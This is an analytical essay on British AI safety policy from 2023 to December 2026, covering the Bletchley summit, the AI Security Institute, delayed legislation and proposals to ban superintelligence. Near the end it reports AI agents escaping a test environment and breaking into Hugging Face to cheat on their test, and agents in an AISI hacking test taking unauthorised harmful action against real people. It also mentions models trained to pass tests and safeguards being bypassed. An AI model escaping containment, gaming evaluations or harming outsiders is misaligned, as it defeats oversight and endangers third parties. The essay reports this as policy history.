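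On 8 November, a week after the summit, Clifford explained the reasoning to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in a hearing transcribed in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He described the summer of 2023 as "the calm before the storm". OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected the models of 2024 to cost ten to a hundred times as much. More investment had made models more capable, he said, but not even their makers could predict what a new one would be able to do. By default, almost anyone would have access to it, including people who wished Britain harm.

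This argument depends on a forecast that larger models would acquire dangerous abilities, not on longtermism or Bostrom's calculations about future lives. Clifford himself described the risk from existing models as "relatively low". A minister who thought extinction far-fetched could still want someone to check whether the next model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

The university network is easier to trace in the taskforce's staff than in the decision to change course. Jade Leung, who had contributed to CLTR's *Future Proof* in 2021, became AISI's chief technology officer. Researchers also helped supply the term "frontier AI". That summer Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors published a proposal for "frontier AI regulation", which would apply only to the few most capable models. Four leading companies then formed a Frontier Model Forum,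 and the government renamed its team the Frontier AI Taskforce, though ministers had not yet adopted the regulation the researchers proposed.

### Why the taskforce did not need a law

Sunak could move this quickly because he did not need to pass a bill. A prime minister decides how to organise the ministries, and in February Sunak had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology by breaking up older ones. The taskforce was a team inside that department. Parliament approves each department's spending under broad headings, so ministers can usually pay for a new team from their department's budget. They can also appoint an outsider to lead it.

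Hogarth's taskforce was modelled on the small team of officials and specialists that bought Covid-19 vaccines, which the government had asked a venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, to lead in 2020. The taskforce's advisory board included the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared beside Clifford, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the department had worried about attracting good people and had been "pleasantly surprised".

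Because the taskforce was set up without legislation, it could not compel a company to do anything, and a later prime minister could close it as easily as Sunak had opened it. Its lack of power over companies became a problem almost at once. According to TIME, nobody in Downing Street knew exactly what "early or priority access" meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers a system learns in training, which anyone who has them can use to run it. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then ask for the same.

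The government dropped the request, and officials privately conceded that they should never have made it. They could do the tests they wanted by typing questions to a model, but that meant using the companies' own computers, where employees might watch. Some researchers feared that a company could then train a model to pass the tests. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests. The testers would not type in classified information, and would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explained that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

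The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the last day of the summit. Mian said the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, with a promise of the same level of funding until the end of the decade. The institute tested Google's Gemini Ultra model before its release and found no significant new dangers, according to two people who spoke to TIME. Irving said such tests can find dangers but cannot show that a model is safe.

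The companies liked the new institute, AISI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government body of this kind to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that it moved as fast as a start-up. His praise is good evidence that AISI was competent, but weaker evidence that it could restrain companies, because they have little reason to complain about a body that cannot stop them releasing a model.

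### The Bletchley summit

On 26 October, a few days before the summit, Sunak spoke at the Royal Society and published the government's analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He discussed weapons, terrorism, fraud and cyber-attacks before turning to the possibility of losing control of AI. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill noted that critics had already complained about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden" focus, but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

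Just over a hundred people gathered at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The first day's discussions dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control and effects on society. The UK government published summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), noting that it did so as chair of the summit and that they were not official policy. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Some Conservatives had objected to inviting China.

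On the second day, ministers from all the countries commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Bengio and loosely modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Sunak meanwhile met Britain's close partners and nine AI developers. The companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford told MPs that the state should be involved because companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons needed for some tests, and because testing delays sales. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival.

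The year's main documents used noticeably different language about the worst outcomes.

| Date in 2023 | Document or speech | Language on extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Pause letter | Asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation |
| 29 March | White paper | "Existential risks", as an example of low probability |
| 24 May | Statement by Sunak and three company heads | "Existential threats", last in a list that began with disinformation |
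| 30 May | Center for AI Safety statement | "Extinction", as a global priority |
| 26 October | Sunak's speech | Loss of human control, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" and unintended problems of control, with no mention of extinction |
| 2 November | Paper founding AISI | An aim to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", with tests for loss of control |

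Sunak went further in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) than the declaration did a week later. The declaration needed the agreement of 28 governments, some of which would probably have refused to sign a statement about extinction. Clifford told MPs that its drafters had kept it "relatively high-level". Every government could accept the word "catastrophic", including those that worried only about hackers and biological weapons.

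Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that the companies' promise was light on detail. Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* said Sunak could justifiably point to some successes, including the presence of the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen.

### The charge that effective altruists captured policy

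In 2023 journalists offered a less flattering explanation of the change. The Citizens, a non-profit organisation of journalists, examined the taskforce's members and found what it called a "combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Byline Times published the findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which also pointed readers to a Politico report on how "Silicon Valley doomers" were influencing Sunak's plans.

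Many of the connections were real. Paul Christiano, one of the taskforce's researchers, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was an OpenAI employee and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He later co-founded the Alignment Research Center, which had received money from effective altruists before the taskforce chose it as a partner. David Krueger, another taskforce researcher, had received about $2.3 million in grants from funders in the movement. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the money, though grants of this kind to an academic normally pay for a research group.

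Christiano and Krueger's work at the taskforce could not have caused the change of course, because Sunak discussed existential threats on 24 May and announced the summit on 7 June, while Hogarth took over the taskforce on 18 June and recruited researchers after that. They could have influenced what the taskforce studied. The movement's older connections with government also do not explain the timing well, because FHI and CSER had been meeting politicians and officials for a decade, and the white paper still contained only a few words on existential risk.

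Effective altruists may have had more influence through the open letters. Tallinn had helped found the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety. Without the movement's money, the extinction statement that Sunak asked about might not have existed.

But money cannot explain why Hinton signed it. He had no part in the movement, he had helped to invent the technology, and he had just left a company that profited from it. Bengio also came to the subject as a scientist, after decades of work on neural networks, though his institute in Montreal had received $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy and about $10 million from Google. Both men show that people could come to the same worry in other ways. Their example does not answer The Citizens' question about why the government had not appointed researchers with a different outlook.

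Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that reporters had "massively oversold" the division between people worried about present harms and those worried about existential ones. The taskforce prepared a demonstration for the summit in which a chatbot gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. Clifford regarded this as a safety problem too. But one demonstration does not show how the taskforce divided its time, and Clifford acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk.

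Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, made a more useful criticism in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He thought the summit worthwhile and accepted that someone should monitor existential risk, but worried about how much effort this would take from other work. He said that years earlier governments had sincerely but wrongly prepared for a "Cyber 9/11", and had paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. The comparison is a fair warning, although it assumes that the large danger will again not happen.

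### What the companies gained

The critics also argued that talk of extinction suited the largest AI companies. The Citizens said it drew attention away from the harm these companies' products were already doing and helped them keep out competitors by "pulling up the drawbridge". Martin similarly worried that rules written with the help of the biggest companies would be too expensive for anyone else to follow.

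Ministers created no licence, fee or legal test for new companies, so the established companies gained no protection from competitors. The large companies also wanted different things. Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its head of global affairs, the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg, to Bletchley to argue that fears about the technology were exaggerated. It also released models for others to download, a practice that many people concerned about extreme risks wanted to restrict.

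The argument about distraction fits the evidence a little better. While ministers worked on the summit, they did little about biased or secretive algorithms. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, pointed out that public bodies had published only six reports under a voluntary standard for disclosing how they used algorithms. But the government had already chosen to rely on voluntary measures and existing regulators in July 2022, when it was paying hardly any attention to extreme risks. The neglect therefore began before the change in 2023, though that change may have made it easier to overlook.

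The companies most clearly influenced the form of the policy. They agreed to have their models tested but not to hand over the weights, and the government accepted those terms. According to TIME, officials thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to press them, because without their cooperation there would be nothing to test. The AI Now Institute warned that AISI could end up as a "provider of voluntary services to large incumbent companies". The companies' bargaining power explains much of why Sunak asked so little of them, though lobbying may not explain why he took up the subject.

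Critics can also point to Sunak's later work for Anthropic, which he joined in 2025 as a paid, part-time senior adviser while still an MP. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted former ministers' jobs, set out conditions in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025). For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the government for Anthropic, start contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids and contracts involving the government. His advice had to be limited to strategy, economics and geopolitics. The ban on using privileged information from his time as prime minister had no end date.

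Sunak said he would give his pay to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had founded. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions. He had never met Anthropic alone, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. Sunak said Anthropic approached him only after he had stepped down as Conservative leader.

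The appointment therefore does not prove that Sunak shaped policy in 2023 to earn a job two years later. The committee relied mainly on what Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office told it, so its finding does not settle every suspicion. It also noted that some of his policies could seem to benefit a company like Anthropic, and that his appointment could appear to give the company unfair access. The appointment does show how close the government was to the companies it hoped to oversee.

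### Standing, Sunak and the new models

Ministers wanted Britain to matter after Brexit. In the white paper the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that leaving the European Union had left Britain "free to establish a regulatory approach" of its own. In June Sunak said he wanted to make the country "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Britain had little chance of leading the world in building models. The AI Now Institute reported that Britain had 1.4% of the world's computing capacity. Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2%, or 1.9% excluding DeepMind.

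Safety was a subject on which a country in that position could still lead. The wish to lead explains the summit well, and perhaps also the invitation to China, since without China the declaration would have looked like an agreement among allies. It does not explain the timing well, because ministers had wanted to set global rules for technology since at least 2021, and that ambition had produced a policy of light regulation in 2022 and again in March 2023. It also does not explain AISI very well, since the institute does much of its work in private, where it cannot impress a foreign audience.

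Sunak's interest in technology helps to explain the speed of the change. He had studied business at Stanford, in Silicon Valley, and had worked with technology companies as an investor. According to TIME, he raised the risks with the company heads himself. But he had been prime minister for five months when the white paper appeared, and he had not yet put extinction on the agenda, so something besides his interest in technology must have persuaded him that the dangers deserved attention.

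The new models are the most likely cause of the shift, but ChatGPT did not change policy by itself. It had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, when ministers still thought it too soon to act. GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared shortly before the white paper, probably too late to change its text, which called existential risk improbable. Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement followed in May, and together these events made it much harder to treat the danger as science fiction. By late May the people building the most advanced systems were also telling the prime minister that they were worried.

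Several of these explanations fit together as Kingdon described. The new models brought the problem to ministers' attention, and Sunak had the power to act and a reason to want a summit. Two of the proposals, the Lords committee's summit and CLTR's plan for tracking technical progress in AI, were in print before the window opened, though no published document shows that Sunak's staff took them from there.

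### No rush to regulate

In his speech of 26 October, Sunak gave the argument for regulation but refused to introduce it. He said that only the companies making the most advanced models were testing them, and that the country should not rely on those companies "marking their own homework". But he said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

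Waiting had some merit, because a law written in 2023 might have fixed rules around chatbots and failed to cover whatever came next, and AISI could gather the knowledge needed for a better law. But waiting left the public relying on promises. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was "not a treaty", and said of the companies' agreement to allow testing that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

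The committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, but the King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the government's plans for the coming year, did not include one. When the Conservative MP Tracey Crouch asked why, Mian replied that no regulator had shown that it lacked the powers it needed. But as Lord Clement-Jones had already pointed out, no regulator was responsible for the development of advanced models, so none was likely to report that it lacked the power to control it.

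Labour attacked the government for doing too little. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, called Sunak "inaction man" for telling the public about risks that "could end our way of life" while declining to hurry. Kyle wanted binding requirements for the companies developing powerful AI. The party explanation predicted this support from the opposition.

The government shifted its position slightly in February 2024, in its response to the consultation on its white paper. Ministers now expected that "all jurisdictions will, in time, want to place targeted mandatory interventions" on the most capable general-purpose systems, but they set no date for doing so in Britain. CLTR replied that moving too slowly also carried considerable risks, including that other countries would increasingly set the terms.

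## Labour in power, 2024 to December 2026

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024 after attacking Sunak for leaving AI safety to promises from companies. In a single sentence of its manifesto, Labour pledged binding rules for the most powerful models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Parliament made creating such images an offence within a year, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. By December 2026, under Labour's second prime minister since the election, Parliament had still not passed rules for the most powerful models.

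The comparison makes a shortage of parliamentary time look like a poor excuse, but deepfakes were politically easier to legislate against. They already had victims who could describe what had happened to them, and almost nobody defended making them. A law on frontier models would have imposed duties on some of the richest companies in the world to prevent a disaster that had not happened.

### A bill that kept receding

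In Keir Starmer's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying list of bills contained none on AI. That November, Peter Kyle, who had called Sunak "inaction man" before becoming technology secretary, still spoke of a bill that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI independence from ministers.

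In January 2025 Starmer adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak. Starmer had asked Clifford how AI could make Britain richer, so most of the plan's fifty recommendations concerned data centres, skills and the use of AI in public services. Its best-known target was to increase the state's computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Clifford still cared about safety, and recommended that the government keep funding and expanding AISI. Starmer gave roughly the same reason as Sunak for delaying regulation, saying his government would test and understand AI first.

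The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with Donald Trump's new administration, and in June that it would take at least another year. By then ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. In March Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced his own bill to create an AI authority. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists only a first reading for that session, a formal stage with no debate.

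### Paris and the new name

The series of international summits that Sunak began at Bletchley continued in Paris in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government complained that the declaration was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against too much regulation.

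Britain and the United States gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing to sign the Paris text. Britain's reason was at least consistent with its earlier policy, because the text contained much less about dangerous capabilities than the Bletchley Declaration. But Britain could have signed the text and said it was too weak, and Starmer was due to meet Trump in Washington two weeks later. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. The refusal is poor evidence of whether Labour still cared about extreme risks.

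Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The change was a loss for people who had wanted the institute to examine discrimination, but it made less difference to those worried about extinction, because AISI kept studying whether people could lose control of advanced models.

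The safety work arguably grew under Starmer. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund for research into making AI systems do what people intend. That December it published a report on trends in frontier AI, and its testers said they had found ways round the safeguards of every system they had examined. AISI also ran the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that ministers had commissioned at Bletchley.

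*Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) describes three years of steady work under both parties. They report that AISI was the only body outside the United States given early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so this praise comes partly from inside the network. The early access still counts in the institute's favour, because Anthropic did not have to grant it.

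Cavanaugh and Singer also compare AISI's tests to crash-testing a car, though a regulator can keep an unsafe car off the road and AISI cannot block a model.

### Why Starmer held back

Labour had promised voters economic growth and had little money to spend on it, which adequately explains the Action Plan. It is a weaker explanation for the missing bill, because the manifesto had promised to regulate only a "handful of companies", and most British businesses would have had no new duties under such a law.

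American investment better explains what happened in 2025. When Trump visited Britain that September, the two governments signed a technology agreement and American companies announced £31 billion of investment. A minister hoping for money on that scale had an obvious reason not to begin with a law aimed at some of the same firms. But Trump's presidency does not explain the first delay, because Joe Biden was still president in July 2024, when Starmer left AI off his list of bills.

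The companies also had very good access to ministers. Kyle signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI in July. According to the Guardian, he and Sam Altman had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, at a cost of up to £2 billion, but nothing came of it. This access makes it plausible that the companies lobbied successfully, but doesn't prove it. Ministers had their own reason to avoid a quarrel, since AISI could test models before release only if the companies cooperated. Ministers also had more to lose by replacing these voluntary arrangements if the institute was doing well under them.

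The dispute over copyright made a short AI bill harder to achieve. In the spring of 2025 peers repeatedly amended the data bill to protect writers and musicians whose work AI developers had used without permission, and an AI bill would have given them another chance to do so. Ministers promised to settle copyright in the same bill, so thousands of people had strong feelings about legislation that would otherwise have concerned only a few companies.

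Under the new government, AISI survived and the promised bill did not. AISI already had staff, money and work under way, while the bill had no equivalent organisation behind it. This pattern favours the civil-service explanation, under which new ministers carry on what they find. The party explanation correctly predicted that Labour would not scrap a Conservative institution, but the absence of a party quarrel was not enough to produce a law.

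Support for binding rules seems to depend as much on whether a politician is in office as on their party. Viscount Camrose was Sunak's minister for AI when the government was refusing to rush into regulation. California Insider reported that by December 2025 he was one of more than 100 lawmakers backing a campaign for binding rules. Kyle had moved away from supporting such rules.

### Burnham takes over

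In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister. His plans centred on regional investment and moving power away from Westminster, and had no obvious connection to superintelligence.

Almost at once Burnham broke up the science and technology department Sunak had created three years earlier, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over much of its work. Peers asked an urgent question about the decision, and the new government came under pressure to explain its funding and strategy, as Saran reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026). Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place at the Cabinet table. AISI carried on through the reorganisation, and at the end of November its website still described it as part of the old department.

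Two incidents that month changed the argument. In one, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The agents had broken in to get information that would help them cheat in their test.

The second incident happened at AISI itself, where security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on 28 July during a routine test of hacking ability. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, testers had set the same challenge 122 times, using several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In ten of those runs an agent took harmful or potentially harmful action against real people and organisations without permission. Staff contained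 the incident within about an hour of finding it, and AISI published an account a week later.

The models misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the testers had deliberately removed protections, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. The results did show that the danger was no longer confined to thought experiments. They also embarrassed the institute, because its own tests had put strangers at risk.

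### A bill to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, had already tried to add a "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that tightens security rules for essential services such as energy and health. His amendment would have given ministers power to shut down dangerous AI. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the proposal, noted in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the amendment could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

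That summer Sobel announced a more ambitious plan in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article in the parliamentary magazine The House. He wrote that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence built with methods like today's, so it would threaten the country that made it as much as any rival. He cited Geoffrey Irving, who had recently stepped down as AISI's chief scientist, for the view that the best plan was not to build such a system yet. Sobel admitted that a British ban might not lead to an international one, but he thought it would force ministers to confront the problem.

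He introduced the bill on 8 September, using a procedure that lets an MP speak for ten minutes in favour of a new law. ControlAI had drafted it, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems, with fines or prison for offenders. It would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The first purpose of ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is to prevent anyone developing such a system in the United Kingdom. The draft also provides for monitoring and restricting work that comes before such a system.

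Those earlier stages matter because the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. Nobody can confirm that a system has this ability until it exists, and by then, on Sobel's own account, it would be too late. An effective ban would therefore have to stop development earlier, when the danger is less obvious. Inspectors would need a measurable threshold for this, and scientists do not agree on one.

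In the Commons, Sobel talked mainly about sovereignty, a case that did not depend on Bostrom's arguments about future generations. He described a superintelligence as a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to build a "coalition of the willing". The signatories came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. Among them were John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, and Arlene Foster, a former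 first minister of Northern Ireland.

The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service who had served Margaret Thatcher, John Major and Tony Blair. Their knowledge of government made them hard to dismiss as cranks, but none of them would have had to carry out the policy. Butler had retired in 1998, so his signature does not show what serving officials thought.

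### The government refuses

Ministers had said before Sobel spoke that they would not support a ban but were "exploring" targeted action on risks to national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). After the letter, they repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

At Labour's conference a few weeks later, Narayan gave another reason for not legislating. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

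Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked lawyers about the claim. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position. Developers can train models on material they own or have licensed. Owners can sue developers who use their work without permission, but such use will rarely be a crime. Another lawyer, Gregor Schmid, pointed to the closest British test case, in which the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

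The Getty case suggests that a developer can avoid the copyright rules by training a model abroad. Sobel's domestic ban would have the same weakness, which is why he wanted a treaty as well. Narayan's argument about infrastructure was also awkward, because it relied on Britain lacking the data centres that his government was trying to build. If nobody could build a superintelligence in Britain, the country would have lost very little by banning it.

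The bill was due to have its second reading, the first stage at which MPs can debate a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November, but it seems that no debate took place. On 18 November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a forthcoming debate as the first of its kind, which would have been wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill five days earlier. Private members' bills low on a Friday's list often run out of time.

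Lake, who led the later debate, is a member of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru. In October he had called for binding rules and an international agreement on superintelligence, as Mansfield reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026). In November he said, "We owe it to future generations to act while we still can". The demand for a law had spread well beyond the governing party, but the people who could pass one still resisted it.

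### Two routes to regulation

Sobel also chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses and several parties. On 14 September, six days after he introduced his bill, the committee called for a different and much broader law. Its main concerns, set out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), were privacy, discrimination and decisions that people cannot challenge.

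The committee proposed duties that increase with the risk a system poses. A few uses would be illegal, such as influencing people without their awareness, and high-risk systems would need approval in advance. A single independent regulator would be able to demand information and punish companies. The committee wanted obligations at every stage because existing law applies mostly to those who use an AI system rather than to those who design it. It also noted that no regulator could test a model before release or block one that posed an unacceptable risk, and that AISI had no statutory power.

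The report weakens the old complaint that concern about extinction distracts politicians from present harms. The same MP campaigned on both within a week, and a regulator able to block a model for violating people's rights could presumably also block one that its developers could not control. There is still some tension between the two causes, because a comprehensive bill gives many more groups something to oppose, as Starmer's ministers had found with copyright, and a government can use the need to get everything right as a reason to pass nothing. *Guardrails for Growth*, a House of Commons report published in November, had a title meant to appeal to both the cautious and the ambitious.

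In mid-October, ministers took a narrower route and proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for the website UnHerd, wrote that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. Companies that refused could face sanctions. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its AI model.

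This looks like the targeted action that ministers had been exploring in September. Sobel had tried to use the same bill for his kill switch, so ministers may have got the idea of using it from him, or they may have chosen it because it was the only suitable bill already before Parliament.

Smith had two good objections. The government had introduced a very broad power at the last main stage for amendments, and she expected only one day of real scrutiny, Monday 26 October. Britain also depends on foreign models, and companies might respond to new rules by releasing them later or not at all. She cited Centre for the Governance of AI research which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. A delay can do harm if British defenders need the model to find flaws before criminals do.

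Those figures give some idea of the clause's possible drawbacks but not of its benefits. They also cover a period when Britain had no special law on frontier models, so at least some of the delays must have had other causes. The bill was still going through Parliament at the end of November. If the clause survives, a British government will be able for the first time to demand the kind of testing it had previously requested from frontier companies.

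### The letter of 29 November

Burnham had promised at his party conference to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He spoke then of a global code that would capture the benefits of AI while recognising its risks, but two months later he sounded much more worried.

In the last week of November a cyber-attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about their research and their worries about the pace of progress. The next day AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, sent him a four-page letter. De Zoete had advised Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, on AI in Downing Street.

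de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) concerned recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Companies were already using AI to develop their next models, they wrote, and this was speeding up the work. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Self, who quoted the letter at length in *Burnham* (2026), also reported their view that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

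Their most important warning for policy was that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might arrive only after it had started. Sunak had asked how he could legislate for something he did not fully understand, and Starmer had wanted to test AI before regulating it. Both assumed that the evidence would come in time to be useful. The government's own experts now doubted that, though their letter did not say what law, if any, should follow.

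Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and spoke about it on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He added that he did not want to be alarmist and that it was not "all doom". He called it "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had grown in importance since July (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

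His proposal was a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. It would rest on four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls guardrails:

- AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
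- AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI was to publish new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham hoped for agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, which would hold its leaders' summit in November 2027, but accepted that the world could not wait that long to act.

The G20 is a sensible place to try, since it includes the United States and China, whose companies develop nearly all the most advanced models. But its members decide by consensus, and their declarations are not binding. In Paris, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign a text that many other G20 countries signed. Burnham's third principle requires that independent experts be able to check developers, but even in Britain AISI still needed the companies' permission to do so. The October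 clause might change that, but on 30 November he only asked the companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help.

### What drove 2026

ControlAI can claim much of the credit for what happened in Parliament. It drafted Sobel's bill and published the September letter, and by the summer over 125 parliamentarians supported its call for binding regulation. More than 100 of them had signed up before the end of 2025, so most of the coalition formed before the July break-in at Hugging Face. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said in December 2025 that most lawmakers had still not heard about superintelligence and its dangers. ControlAI explained the subject to them one at a time, and this seems to have worked.

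But ministers gave ControlAI little of what it asked for. They rejected the ban, and the clause they proposed in October was about testing companies that supply essential services. Over 125 parliamentarians backed the general call, but just over 70 signed a letter supporting a specific ban. The short time available to collect signatures may partly explain the gap, but the Future Generations Bill similarly had plenty of goodwill until ministers had to decide whether to accept its costs.

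The older university network is harder to see, though one of ControlAI's supporters was Lord Browne, the former defence secretary who had endorsed CLTR's *Future Proof* and been a visiting researcher at CSER. Warnings also came from institutions with no particular connection to Oxford or Cambridge philosophy. The Bank of England warned of the risks of frontier models in November, and the National Cyber Security Centre told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. They were concerned with banks and power stations, and would probably have given the same warnings if nobody had founded FHI.

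AISI had more direct influence on the prime minister. Burnham repeated its central judgement almost word for word, and recursive self-improvement is a technical idea that a politician would be unlikely to take up without expert advice. The heads of two companies had also spoken to him the day before the letter, so it is impossible to say exactly whose warning moved him. Haas argued that experts have lasting influence once they hold posts inside government, and AISI in 2026 is the best British example. The institute existed because of decisions made in 2023, but it persuaded a prime minister from another party who had come to office with different priorities.

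Even so, AISI had been warning about advanced models for years, and Starmer had not made a statement like Burnham's. Recent events probably explain why Burnham made his when he did. The break-in at Hugging Face was followed by reports that agents from American companies had tried to attack government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest at what he saw as AI companies' failure to act responsibly. Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He was dealing with the attack on the pensions department when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, and much of what he announced concerned cyber-security.

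These events also fitted the ordinary work of government best. A minister who doubts that AI could cause human extinction is still accountable when a benefits system stops working. That helped turn concern into funding and a bill, but it may have pushed policy towards preventing damage by hackers and away from the less familiar problem in AISI's letter.

### Attention, institutions and law

| | Starmer, July 2024 to July 2026 | Burnham, July to early December 2026 |
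|---|---|---|
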